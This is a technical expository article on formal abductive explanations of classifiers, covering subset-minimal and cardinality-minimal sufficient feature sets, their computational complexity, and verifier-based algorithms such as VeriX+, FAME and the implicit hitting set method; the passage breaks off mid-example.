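# Subset-minimal and cardinality-minimal abductive explanations: how hard each is to find, and which one a safety argument needs

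## Sufficient sets of features and two ways they can be minimal

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed list of classes. The input consists of features, such as the answers on a loan application or the pixels of an image. An abductive explanation of a classifier's decision is a set of features whose values in that input guarantee the decision, whatever values the remaining features take. If income and outstanding debt form such a set for a refused loan, the model would have refused the loan whatever the applicant's age, address and employer.

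Abductive explanations belong to formal explainable AI, which requires a proof of whatever an explanation claims about a model. Most explanation tools don't provide one. LIME, for instance, samples inputs near the one being explained and fits a simple model to them. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) objected that such heuristics don't guarantee the quality of an explanation, including how close it is to the smallest possible size.

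A sufficient set of features can be called "as small as possible" either because none of its features is superfluous or because no other sufficient set has fewer features. A set can meet the first condition but not the second, even for a function of just three features. For some models, the smallest set is much harder to find than one without superfluous features.

### When a set of features is sufficient

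Write f for the classifier, x for the input and S for a set of its features. S is a sufficient set for the decision f(x) when

f(z) = f(x) for every allowed input z that agrees with x on S.

An input z agrees with x on S if it has the same value as x on every feature in S. Its other features can take any value. The sufficiency check is the problem of deciding whether a given S is sufficient.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses a toy college admissions classifier. It admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of a high grade average, work experience or a previous application. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are low. Passing the exam and having applied before form a sufficient set for his admission, as do passing the exam and having work experience. Passing the exam alone is not sufficient,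 because the classifier rejects a first-time applicant who passed it but has low grades and no work experience.

Whether a set is sufficient depends on which inputs are allowed. The strictest reading allows every combination of feature values. Work on neural networks often allows only a perturbation ball, meaning the inputs within a stated distance ε of x. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) and *FAME* (2026) both define sufficiency this way. A set that is sufficient over the whole input space is also sufficient inside the ball, because the ball is part of that space. The reverse is not always true, so explanations computed in a ball tend to be smaller and give a weaker guarantee. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), explanations for a heart disease dataset averaged 29.1% of the features with ε = 0.1, and 61.2% when the free features could take any value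 between the extremes in the training data.

If no perturbation within the ε-ball changes the prediction, the empty set is already a sufficient explanation. *VeriX* (2022), a method for explaining neural networks with a verifier, treats this case as a sign that ε is too small to yield a meaningful explanation. The size of an explanation therefore means little unless we know which inputs the explanation covers.

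Sufficiency alone is a weak requirement. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) point out in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that the set of all features is always sufficient, because the only input that agrees with x on every feature is x itself. A tool could therefore return the whole input every time and be correct without being informative. The paper adds that a sufficient set with fewer features gives more information about the decision. With 20 yes-or-no features, for example, a sufficient set of 10 determines the class of 1,024 inputs, and a sufficient set of 5 determines the class of 32,768.

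### Subset-minimal and cardinality-minimal

A sufficient set is a subset-minimal explanation if no proper subset of it is sufficient. It is a cardinality-minimal explanation if no sufficient set for the same input has fewer features.

Every cardinality-minimal explanation is also subset-minimal. If S has the fewest features of all sufficient sets, then a proper subset of S, having fewer still, cannot be sufficient. The converse is false, and Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give a compact counterexample. Take three features with values 0 or 1 and let

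f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), at the input (1, 1, 1), where f returns 1.

There are eight sets of features to consider.

| Features held at 1 | Sufficient? | An input that breaks the guarantee | Minimal in which sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | (0, 0, 0) | |
| {1} | yes | | both |
| {2} | no | (0, 1, 0) | |
| {3} | no | (0, 0, 1) | |
| {1, 2} | yes | | neither: 2 is superfluous |
| {1, 3} | yes | | neither: 3 is superfluous |
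| {2, 3} | yes | | subset-minimal only |
| {1, 2, 3} | yes | | neither |

The set {2, 3} is subset-minimal because the guarantee fails if either feature is removed. It is still twice the size of {1}, and the two sets have no features in common.

Both notions depend on the input. At (0, 1, 1) the same function also returns 1, but feature 1 no longer helps, and {2, 3} is the only subset-minimal explanation and therefore the smallest.

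Every decision has at least one explanation of each kind, because the full set of features is sufficient and has only finitely many subsets. A decision can also have many explanations of either kind. For example, suppose a classifier takes a majority vote over an odd number of yes-or-no features, and all of them are 1. Any bare majority of the features is sufficient and no smaller set is, so each bare majority is both subset-minimal and cardinality-minimal. With 21 features, a bare majority is 11, and this single decision has 352,716 smallest explanations.

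### Adding features never breaks a guarantee

Sufficiency is upward closed, meaning that if S is sufficient and T contains S, then T is sufficient. This holds because any allowed z that agrees with x on T also agrees with x on S, so f(z) = f(x).

The proof works for any choice of allowed inputs, including a ball. It fails if the prediction need only hold with high probability, a weaker guarantee that Bassan and colleagues also study.

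Because sufficiency is upward closed, we can confirm that a sufficient set S is subset-minimal by removing each feature on its own and checking that the remaining set is insufficient. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) builds this test into its definition. If a proper subset S′ of S were sufficient, removing any one feature outside S′ would leave a set that still contains S′ and is therefore sufficient, so one of these checks would show that S is not minimal. For ten features, this takes ten checks instead of the 1,023 needed to check every proper subset.

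Cardinality-minimality has no comparable shortcut. In the example above, {2, 3} passes every single-removal test, and showing that it is not the smallest sufficient set requires looking at a set that is not a subset of it.

### Contrastive explanations

An abductive explanation shows why the model decided as it did, while a contrastive explanation shows why it did not decide otherwise. A contrastive explanation is a set C of features such that changing only those features can change the prediction, meaning that some allowed input z differs from x only on features in C and has f(z) ≠ f(x).

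In the three-feature example, changing feature 1 alone leaves the decision unchanged, because features 2 and 3 together suffice for it. Changing features 2 and 3 also leaves it unchanged, because feature 1 suffices by itself. Changing features 1 and 2 gives (0, 0, 1), where f returns 0, so {1, 2} is contrastive. By symmetry, so is {1, 3}. These are the two subset-minimal contrastive explanations.

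The first list contains {1} and {2, 3}, and the second contains {1, 2} and {1, 3}. A hitting set of a collection is a set that shares at least one element with every set in the collection. The sets on the first list are exactly the subset-minimal hitting sets of the second, meaning that removing any element from one of them leaves a set that is no longer a hitting set. The sets on the second list are likewise exactly the subset-minimal hitting sets of the first. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this relation for classifiers in general, and *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) shows that it still holds inside a perturbation ball.

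The reason is short:

- S is sufficient exactly when the features outside S do not form a contrastive set, since the two definitions negate each other.
- Contrastive sets are upward closed as well, so this amounts to saying that no contrastive set lies wholly outside S.
- In other words, S hits every contrastive set.

A cardinality-minimal explanation is accordingly a smallest hitting set of the contrastive explanations, a fact on which the standard algorithms for finding one rely.

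### How computer scientists grade the difficulty

A few terms from complexity theory describe how hard an explanation is to find. Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the work of answering them grows with the size of the problem, which here consists of the model and the input.

The class P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in time bounded by a polynomial in that size. NP contains the questions where every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can verify in polynomial time. "Is there an allowed input that agrees with x on S and gets a different class?" is in NP for any model that runs quickly on an input, because such an input is itself the certificate and running the model verifies it. coNP contains the questions where every "no" has a short certificate. The sufficiency check is in coNP, since a single counterexample shows that S is not sufficient.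 Confirming a "yes" may take much more work. With 30 free yes-or-no features, there are over a billion inputs to rule out, unless the model's structure makes it possible to avoid checking each one.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and few researchers expect to.

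An oracle is a solver whose calls each count as a single step, however long they really take. In practice, the oracle is a SAT solver, which decides whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment, or a neural network verifier. Barceló and colleagues define Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma-two-p") as the class of problems solvable in NP with an oracle for NP questions. NP and coNP make up the first level of the polynomial hierarchy, and Σ₂ᵖ is on the second.

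The question "Is there a sufficient set with at most k features?" belongs to this class because one can guess a set S and then ask the oracle whether any input shows that S is not sufficient. The question has the form "there exists a set such that for all inputs", and the switch from "exists" to "for all" adds a level. Finding a smallest explanation is at least as hard as answering this question, because one can answer it by counting the features in a smallest explanation and comparing the count with k.

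Theorists strongly believe, but have not proved, that P is smaller than NP and NP smaller than Σ₂ᵖ. If the hierarchy does not collapse, a polynomial number of calls to an NP oracle cannot solve a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that one call per feature is enough to find a subset-minimal explanation. The complexity gap between finding subset-minimal and cardinality-minimal explanations depends on the class of model.

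### From abduction in logic to classifiers

The word "abductive" comes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in the late nineteenth century described abduction as inference from a surprising observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Several hypotheses can usually explain the same observation, so researchers who formalised abduction needed rules for preferring some over others. *A Measure of Arbitrariness in Abductive Explanations* (Caroprese, Trubitsyna and colleagues, 2014) names subset minimality and cardinality minimality as the two most common rules.

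Their example is a security breach at a warehouse. A breach requires that someone with an account made an unauthorised access. Tom is on the staff and has finished his training, so blaming him takes two assumptions, that he made the access and that his clearance is current. Mary is on the staff but has no training on record, so blaming her takes three assumptions, including that she finished her training. Neither set of assumptions contains the other, so subset minimality keeps both explanations, while cardinality minimality drops the one blaming Mary because it is larger.

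In 1995 Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob analysed the computational complexity of logic-based abduction under several preferences among explanations, including subset-minimality and cardinality-minimality. Ignatiev and colleagues cite that analysis for the claim that computing a cardinality-minimal explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

The idea of a prime implicant came separately, from the theory of Boolean functions. A prime implicant of a formula is a combination of variable values that forces the formula to be true and no longer does so if any value is removed. The example function has two, x1 = 1 on its own and x2 = 1 together with x3 = 1. Prime implicants are defined for the whole function, but an explanation is for one input, so it must be a prime implicant that the input satisfies. The input (0, 1, 1) satisfies only the second, so it has only one explanation.

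Both strands reached machine learning in 2018. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) compiled these classifiers into decision diagrams and used the diagrams to compute what they called prime-implicant explanations, or PI-explanations. Later that year Ignatiev and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019, recast the task as abduction. The model is the background theory, the prediction is the observation, and the input's feature values are the available hypotheses. Their method applies to any model that can be encoded as constraints for a suitable solver, and they tested it on neural networks.

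The hypotheses about Tom and Mary are guesses, and a theory with fewer assumptions is arguably more likely to be true. But an input's feature values are known facts, and {1} and {2, 3} are both sufficient, so preferring the smaller set for a classifier has to rest on other grounds, such as ease of reading or the number of inputs it covers.

### The competing names

Papers in this field use the same words, including "minimal", for different things. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) uses "minimal/minimum" interchangeably to describe an abductive explanation, although the definition requires only that no feature be superfluous. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines the usual abbreviations most carefully, with a weak AXp being any sufficient set and an AXp a subset-minimal one. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) uses the unambiguous term "minimum-size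 abductive explanation" for a smallest sufficient set.

| Name | Where | What it denotes |
|---|---|---|
| weak AXp | *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* | sufficient set |
| abductive explanation | *FAME* | sufficient set |
| sufficient reason | Barceló and colleagues | sufficient set |
| sufficient reason | Darwiche and Hirth | subset-minimal explanation |
| PI-explanation | Shih and colleagues | subset-minimal explanation |
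| optimal robust explanation | *VeriX* | subset-minimal explanation within a ball |
| minimum-size abductive explanation | *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* | cardinality-minimal explanation |
| minimum-cardinality explanation | Shih and colleagues | none of these |

The last row is the most misleading. A minimum-cardinality explanation in the sense of Shih and colleagues starts from an input that the model classified positively and switches as many of its positive features to negative as possible without changing the decision. The result is a complete input, and its "cardinality" is the number of positive features left. For monotone classifiers, where turning a feature positive can never turn a positive decision negative, the remaining positive features form a smallest sufficient set, but for other classifiers they need not. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a US congressman's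 party from 16 votes, and for one Republican the minimum-cardinality explanations retained three yes-votes. The same decision had two smallest sufficient sets of nine votes each, with five no-votes in one and four in the other.

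## Finding an explanation that cannot be shrunk

The set of all features is always sufficient, so one way to find a subset-minimal explanation is to start with all of them and go through them one at a time, removing a feature whenever the others that remain still guarantee the prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues used this procedure, called the deletion algorithm, to explain neural networks, and most later tools refine it. The algorithm needs the classifier, the input and an order for testing the features.

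1. Let S be the set of all features.
2. Take the next feature in the order and check whether S without that feature is sufficient.
3. If it is, remove the feature from S. If not, keep it.
4. Return to step 2 until every feature has had its turn, then output S.

S stays sufficient throughout, because step 3 removes a feature only after a successful check. It is less obvious that one pass is enough. The algorithm may keep a feature while S is still large and then remove others, so the kept feature might seem to have become unnecessary by the end.

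Upward closure rules this out. Write M for the output, and suppose that M without one of its features, i, were sufficient. When the algorithm tested i, S still contained all of M, so S without i contained M without i and was sufficient as well. The algorithm would then have removed i, but it kept it. So no single feature can leave M, and a sufficient set that passes every single-removal test is subset-minimal. (The argument fails for guarantees that hold only with high probability.)

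### The order decides which explanation comes out

We can run the algorithm in two different orders on the same three-feature function, f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), at the input (1, 1, 1).

| Order | Feature tested | Is the rest sufficient? | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | {2, 3}: yes | {2, 3} |
| | 2 | {3}: no, (0, 0, 1) gives 0 | {2, 3} |
| | 3 | {2}: no, (0, 1, 0) gives 0 | {2, 3} |
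| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | {1, 2}: yes | {1, 2} |
| | 2 | {1}: yes | {1} |
| | 1 | { }: no, (0, 0, 0) gives 0 | {1} |

Both orders that begin with feature 1 end at {2, 3}, and the other four end at {1}. In general, the algorithm can find any subset-minimal explanation by testing the features outside it first, because it will remove all of them and then keep the rest. So some order always leads to a smallest explanation. But ten features already have over 3.6 million orders, and the algorithm provides no way to tell which ones lead to a smallest explanation.

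The order in which features are tested also affects whether an explanation makes sense to a person. Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits in MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images. When they went through the pixels from the top left to the bottom right, the algorithm removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. This explanation is logically correct, but it gives no reasonable hint of why the network saw a 1 or a 3. They got other explanations by removing the pixels far from the centre first, or the dark ones first.

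Later tools choose the order by estimating how much each feature matters and testing the least important ones first. *VeriX* measures how far the network's confidence moves when a single pixel is blanked or inverted. In its experiments, this order almost always gave smaller explanations than 100 random orders. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that blanking a pixel has little to do with a guarantee about small perturbations, and introduced a successor called VeriX+. It lets one pixel vary within the perturbation ball, computes a lower bound on the score of the predicted class, and tests the pixels with the highest bounds first. On a convolutional network for German traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset), the new order cut the average explanation from 569.0 pixels to 355.8. On a convolutional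 MNIST network, it cut the average only from 105.7 to 100.8.

### What a check costs

With n features, the deletion algorithm makes exactly n sufficiency checks. If the model runs in polynomial time, each check is a single call to an NP oracle. If the check itself takes polynomial time, the whole search does too.

Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers*, proved that the converse also holds under a mild condition, so a fast way to find subset-minimal explanations would give a fast sufficiency check. The condition is that fixing some features of a model in the class leaves another model in the class, as it does for linear classifiers. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient for an accepted input then amounts to checking whether the model with those features fixed accepts every input. To find out, we can run this new model on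 any input. If it rejects the input, the answer is no. If it accepts, we compute a subset-minimal explanation, and the answer is yes exactly when the explanation is empty.

Many classifiers compute a score and accept when it exceeds a threshold. A set S of fixed features is sufficient for an acceptance if the lowest score that the free features can produce still exceeds the threshold. For a linear score, we find this minimum by setting each free feature to the value that contributes least. Suppose the score is 3a + 2b + c, where each feature is 0 or 1, the threshold is 2.5, and all three features are 1 in the accepted input. With only a fixed, the lowest score is 3, so {a} is sufficient. With only b fixed, the lowest score is 2, so {b} is not sufficient.

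Explaining a refusal requires finding the highest score instead, which can be much harder. Cooper and Marques-Silva give the example of submodular scores, where raising one feature adds less when the others are already high. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for minimising such a score over finite ordered domains, but none exists for maximising it unless P = NP. A bank using such a model could quickly explain every loan it granted but might have no efficient way to explain its refusals.

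Neural networks have no such shortcut in either direction. As *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* points out, each of the n checks is an NP-hard query to a verifier, and n may be in the thousands for an image.

### Testing many features at once

Binary search can remove many features with a single check. As implemented in VeriX+, it splits the features into two halves and checks whether the whole first half can be removed. If so, it removes that half and checks the other. If not, it splits the failing half again, and so on down to single features. Because sufficiency is upward closed, a batch passes exactly when each of its features would have passed in turn, so binary search outputs the same set as checking the features one by one in the same order.

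When QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for over-constrained problems, cannot remove the first half, it instead tests whether it can remove the second. If it can remove neither, it searches the first half while holding the second fixed, then searches the second while holding fixed whatever it kept from the first. This effectively changes the order of the search, so QuickXplain can find a different set, often a smaller one.

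Wu and colleagues worked out the fewest and the most checks that their versions need.

| Method | Fewest checks | Most checks | With 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | n | n | 784 |
| Binary search | 2 | fewer than 2n | 2 to under 1,568 |
| QuickXplain | ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 | 2(n − 1) | 10 to 1,566 |

Both batch methods need the fewest checks when no feature has to stay and the most when every feature does, in which case they are slower than the plain pass. If binary search ends with k features, at most k batches can fail at each of the roughly log₂ n levels of halving, so the number of checks grows like k log n. This saves many checks when k is a small fraction of n and none when k is close to n.

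Any method that learns about the model only through yes-or-no sufficiency checks needs at least k + 1 of them to output a set M of k features, when k is smaller than n. One check must return "yes" for M. For each feature i in M, another check must return "no" for some set that contains the rest of M but not i. These k sets are all different, because each leaves out a different feature of M.

A counting argument gives a higher lower bound on the number of checks when explanations are small. For any k features there is a model whose only explanation is those features, and telling all of these models apart takes at least log₂ C(n, k) yes-or-no answers, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. For 105 of 784 pixels this comes to about 440 checks. A method can need fewer checks on a particular image if it tests the pixels in an order that puts the disposable ones next to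 each other, so a good order saves time as well as making the explanation smaller.

The running times mostly fit this pattern. With the order held the same, binary search cut the average time for the convolutional MNIST network from 398.9 to 46.3 seconds, and the explanations kept about 13% of the pixels. For a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the explanations kept more than half of the pixels, and the time fell only from 357.7 to 292.2 seconds. Running time also depends on which checks are run, because some take far longer than others. The convolutional CIFAR-10 network had even larger explanations, but binary search still more than halved its time.

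De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban found in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) that binary search stops saving queries partway through. Their algorithm, FaVeX, starts with binary search and switches to testing one feature at a time after the first failure on a single feature. By then, long runs of removable features are unlikely, so testing more batches mostly wastes queries.

### The evidence that nothing more can go

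A proof that a set is sufficient, together with one counterexample for each feature in it, shows that the set is subset-minimal. The counterexample for feature i is an allowed input that agrees with x on all the other features in the set but gets a different class. For {2, 3} in the example, the two counterexamples are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0).

The deletion algorithm collects evidence that its final set is sufficient and subset-minimal as it runs. Each time it keeps a feature, the solver has found a counterexample that agrees with x on every other feature still in S. The final set is contained in S, so the same counterexample shows that the final set needs that feature. The last successful check proves sufficiency. If no check succeeded, the final set is the full input and needs no proof.

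The counterexamples are easy to confirm, but we must either trust the verifier or check its proof to know that the set is sufficient. Without the counterexamples, we would still know that the set is sufficient, but not whether it could be smaller.

### When the verifier gives no answer

Given enough time, a complete verifier returns either a proof or a counterexample. In practice, verifiers run with a time limit, and some use approximate bounds that are too loose to settle every query, so they can also return "unknown". VeriX+ treats "unknown" as a failed check and keeps the feature. The guarantee still holds, because every removal rests on a proof. But a feature kept because time ran out has no counterexample to show it is needed, so it may be superfluous.

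De Palma and colleagues work through an example using a small network trained on breast cancer data, with nine features that can each move by up to 0.6. The verifier proved that features 1 to 5 could vary together and found a counterexample for feature 6. It ran out of time on feature 7, proved that feature 8 could vary too, and ran out of time on feature 9. The output was {6, 7, 9}, but the verifier had found a counterexample only for feature 6.

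De Palma and colleagues propose marking an undecided feature as unknown and letting it vary in all later checks, instead of fixing it. When FaVeX did this with feature 7 after the timeout, the verifier searched a larger region, where counterexamples are easier to find, and found one for 8 and one for 9. The output was {6, 7, 8, 9}, with 6, 8 and 9 marked as decisive and 7 as unknown. The researchers call such a set verifier-optimal and prove that with a complete verifier it is an ordinary subset-minimal explanation.

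With an incomplete verifier, a counterexample found for a feature may not prove that the feature is needed. The earlier run showed that {6, 7, 9} is sufficient, so feature 8 can be removed. The counterexample for feature 8 also changes feature 7, so it proves only that {6, 9} is not sufficient. The example doesn't meet the paper's own definition, which requires that the verifier be unable to free any one further feature. A verifier-optimal explanation is better read as a ranking of features than as a set that cannot be shrunk.

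The ranking is still useful for large networks. De Palma and colleagues say that existing tools can compute provably subset-minimal explanations for networks of 20 to 60 ReLUs (units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise). They also tried the ordinary method on networks with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing 60 seconds per query. After several hours per image it had found no counterexamples, so it could not show that any of the pixels it kept had to stay. FaVeX found counterexamples on networks of that size once the undecided pixels were allowed to vary.

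### What the tools achieve on neural networks

In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues explained the predictions of neural networks that distinguished two MNIST digits and had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units. On average, explaining one image took about 53 seconds, and the explanation kept 64% of the pixels. They used a mixed-integer linear programming solver, which handles linear constraints over both whole and real numbers. SMT solvers, the other type they tried, produced no explanation within an hour.

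Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with VeriX+ on six image classifiers, with perturbations of 5% for MNIST and 1% for the other datasets. They took the first 100 test images and left out those for which the empty set was sufficient. Both tools send their queries to Marabou, a neural network verifier. The table gives the average number of pixels in an explanation and the average time to find one.

| Network | VeriX | VeriX+ with binary search | VeriX+ with QuickXplain |
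|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 186.7 in 92 s | 179.5 in 28 s | 179.0 in 32 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 105.7 in 439 s | 100.8 in 42 s | 100.6 in 47 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529.4 in 615 s | 333.6 in 150 s | 333.4 in 196 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569.0 in 1,898 s | 355.8 in 251 s | 355.3 in 330 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 in 438 s | 465.8 in 239 s | 465.7 in 317 s |
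| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 in 1,617 s | 553.5 in 371 s | 552.8 in 482 s |

QuickXplain helped noticeably only with the older order. On the convolutional traffic sign network, it reduced the average explanation from 569.0 to 506.0 pixels. With the better order, it reduced the average by less than one pixel on every network and took longer than binary search. The networks are also tiny by current standards. The fully connected ones for MNIST and GTSRB have two hidden layers of ten units each.

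*FAME*, from March 2026, doesn't process features in a fixed order. It can't test every feature separately and free all those that pass, because two features may each be freeable alone but not together. In the three-feature example, we can free feature 1 or feature 2, but if we free both, the input (0, 0, 1) gets a different class. If a counterexample shows that a feature can't be added to those already freed, that feature has to stay whichever others are freed later, so a tool can run many of these tests in parallel.

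To free a batch of features safely, FAME uses linear bounds on the network's outputs. For each competing class, the bounds give a limit on how much that class can gain on the predicted one without overtaking it, and the most each feature can add to that gain. FAME can free any batch whose total stays within every limit. One of the paper's examples has two competing classes with limits of 10 and 20, and three features that can add at most (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3). FAME frees the third feature first because it uses at most 30% of either limit, less than the other two. The first feature also fits, for a total of (5, 11). Adding the second would bring the total for the first class to 12, over its limit of 10, so FAME keeps the second feature.

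Loose bounds let FAME free fewer features in each batch. It tightens the bounds by assuming that only a limited number of further features can vary at once, and it recomputes them after each batch. When it cannot free another batch, it tests the remaining features one by one with the same bounds. The resulting explanation is minimal only relative to these bounds, so an optional last stage runs VeriX+ with the exact verifier on the features still in it.

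| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 in 13.9 s | 225.1 in 8.8 s | 224.4 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 in 56.7 s | 122.1 in 5.6 s | 113.5 in 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.4 in 56.2 s | 332.7 in 5.3 s | 332.7 in 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.3 in 185.0 s | 322.4 in 7.4 s | 322.4 in 138.1 s |

The last two columns show how many extra pixels the loose bounds leave in the explanations. The exact verifier removed 8.6 more pixels on average from the convolutional MNIST explanations and almost none from the others. On three of the four networks, FAME's unrefined sets were smaller than the ones VeriX+ found alone, because the two tools reach different subset-minimal sets. On the fully connected traffic sign network they were larger, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of consistently smaller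 explanations. *FAME* reports 280.2 pixels for VeriX+ on the fully connected MNIST network, while Wu and colleagues report 179.5 at the same perturbation size, so comparisons are safer within one paper than between the two.

*FAME* also covers ResNet-2B, a small residual network for CIFAR-10 with five convolutional layers. VeriX+ with the exact verifier timed out or ran out of memory on this network every time. A single round of FAME's batch method freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated tightening raised this to 476 but took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. The reported average for the full pipeline is only 241, even though its extra stage can only free more pixels, so the two averages presumably cover different images. With 241 pixels freed, the explanation still contains 783, about three quarters of the image, and there is no way yet to tell how many of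 them remain only because the bounds were too loose.

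## Finding the smallest explanation

The deletion algorithm never adds back a feature it has removed. In the three-feature example, f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at the input (1, 1, 1), once it removes feature 1, it can no longer find the smallest explanation, {1}. The sufficiency check allows this removal because the remaining set, {2, 3}, is sufficient.

Letting the algorithm swap features back in would help here, but not in general. When f = (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4 AND x5) and all five features are 1, the deletion algorithm can end at {3, 4, 5}. Replacing any one of these features with 1 or 2 gives an insufficient set, such as {1, 4, 5}. A search that swaps one feature at a time is therefore stuck at three features, although {1, 2} is sufficient.

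Checking every set of k features for sufficiency shows whether an explanation of size k or smaller exists, because adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. But a 784-pixel image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, and each one needs a separate check.

### One set against all inputs

As a yes-or-no question about a model f, an input x and a number k, the problem reads:

There is a set S of at most k features such that f(z) = f(x) for every allowed z that agrees with x on S.

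The appendix to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* defines Σ₂ᵖ by the same pattern. A question belongs to the class if the answer for an instance w is "yes" exactly when there is a short string u such that, for every short string v, a polynomial-time test accepts w, u and v together. "Short" means polynomial in the length of w. Here w consists of the model, the input x and k, while u lists the features in S and v is another input z. The test counts the features in S, compares z with x on S, and runs the model on z. With n yes-or-no features, S and z take n bits each, so both are short.

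The problem is hard because a single S has to work for every z. If sufficiency can be checked in polynomial time, as it can for some simple models, that check covers the "for all" condition and the question is in NP.

The smallest contrastive explanation is easier to find than the smallest sufficient set. A contrastive set of at most k features exists if there is a set C of that size and an input z that differs from x only on C and gets another class. Since C and z only need to exist, a single search can look for both by seeking an input with at most k changed features and a different class. Barceló and colleagues proved that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks, whereas the question about sufficient sets is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for the same networks. Binary search over k finds the size of the smallest contrastive set of a 784-pixel image with about ten calls to an NP oracle. No comparable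 method is known for the smallest sufficient set.

### Why the two kinds of explanation determine each other

A set is sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive set. Every contrastive set contains a subset-minimal one, so the subset-minimal explanations are exactly the subset-minimal hitting sets of the subset-minimal contrastive explanations.

The same argument proves the converse. A set C is contrastive exactly when the features outside C are not sufficient, meaning no sufficient set lies entirely outside C. So C is contrastive exactly when it hits every sufficient set, and the subset-minimal contrastive explanations are the subset-minimal hitting sets of the subset-minimal explanations. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) gives a similar proof that also covers inputs with missing values.

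In the three-feature example, the subset-minimal contrastive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Feature 1 hits both, and without it we need features 2 and 3, so the subset-minimal abductive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}. In the other direction, a set that hits both {1} and {2, 3} must contain feature 1 and at least one of features 2 and 3, so the minimal ones are {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

The duality also implies that a feature belongs to every explanation exactly when changing it alone can change the decision. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature appears in some subset-minimal explanation exactly when it appears in some subset-minimal contrastive one. This is because removing feature i from a subset-minimal explanation leaves a set that misses some contrastive explanation the full set hit, so that contrastive explanation must contain i.

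The idea comes from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, which concerned faulty devices. A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given how the device behaves. Each conflict contains at least one broken component, so the minimal diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* derives the duality for classifiers from this result. The input's feature values, written as constraints, contradict the constraint that the model returns a different class. A minimal set of feature values that produces the contradiction is an abductive explanation, and a minimal set whose removal resolves it is a contrastive one. Solvers for contradictory formulas can therefore compute explanations with little modification.

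The argument relies only on upward closure, so it applies to more than input features. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies it to circuits, which are parts of a neural network that reproduce its behaviour while the rest is altered. If enlarging a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful, a smallest faithful circuit is a smallest hitting set of the blocking sets, which are sets of parts whose alteration breaks every circuit that leaves them all out.

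The duality depends on what counts as a changed decision. Suppose a bank's model sorts applications into "grant", "refuse" and "refer to a person", and has refused one. If we collect only the changes that lead to "grant", a set that hits all of them guarantees that the model will not grant the loan, but the model might still refer the application to a person. To guarantee the refusal, we must collect the changes that lead to either of the other classes.

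One way to find a smallest explanation is to list all the subset-minimal ones and take the shortest. According to *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, there is no known way to list abductive explanations without also finding contrastive ones. The paper reports results from listing both for boosted tree models, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, in this case 50 per class. On a German credit dataset, the average decision had 59 abductive and 67 contrastive explanations, and listing them took 17 seconds. On a dataset of online loans, there were about two of each, and listing them took a tenth of a second. Complete lists can also be impractically long. The majority vote over 21 features has 352,716 explanations.

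### The implicit hitting set algorithm

To find a cardinality-minimal explanation, the algorithm that Ignatiev and colleagues use collects contrastive sets one at a time and stops as soon as it has enough, without listing them all.

1. Start with an empty collection Γ of sets to hit.
2. Compute a smallest hitting set h of Γ. While Γ is empty, h is the empty set.
3. Check whether h is sufficient.
4. If it is, output h and stop.
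5. If it is not, take the solver's counterexample, an input z that agrees with x on h and gets a different class.
6. Add to Γ the set of features on which z differs from x, and return to step 2.

On the three-feature example, the algorithm can run as follows.

| Sets in Γ | Smallest hitting set h | Counterexample | Set added to Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | { } | (0, 0, 0) | {1, 2, 3} |
| {1, 2, 3} | {2} | (0, 1, 0) | {1, 3} |
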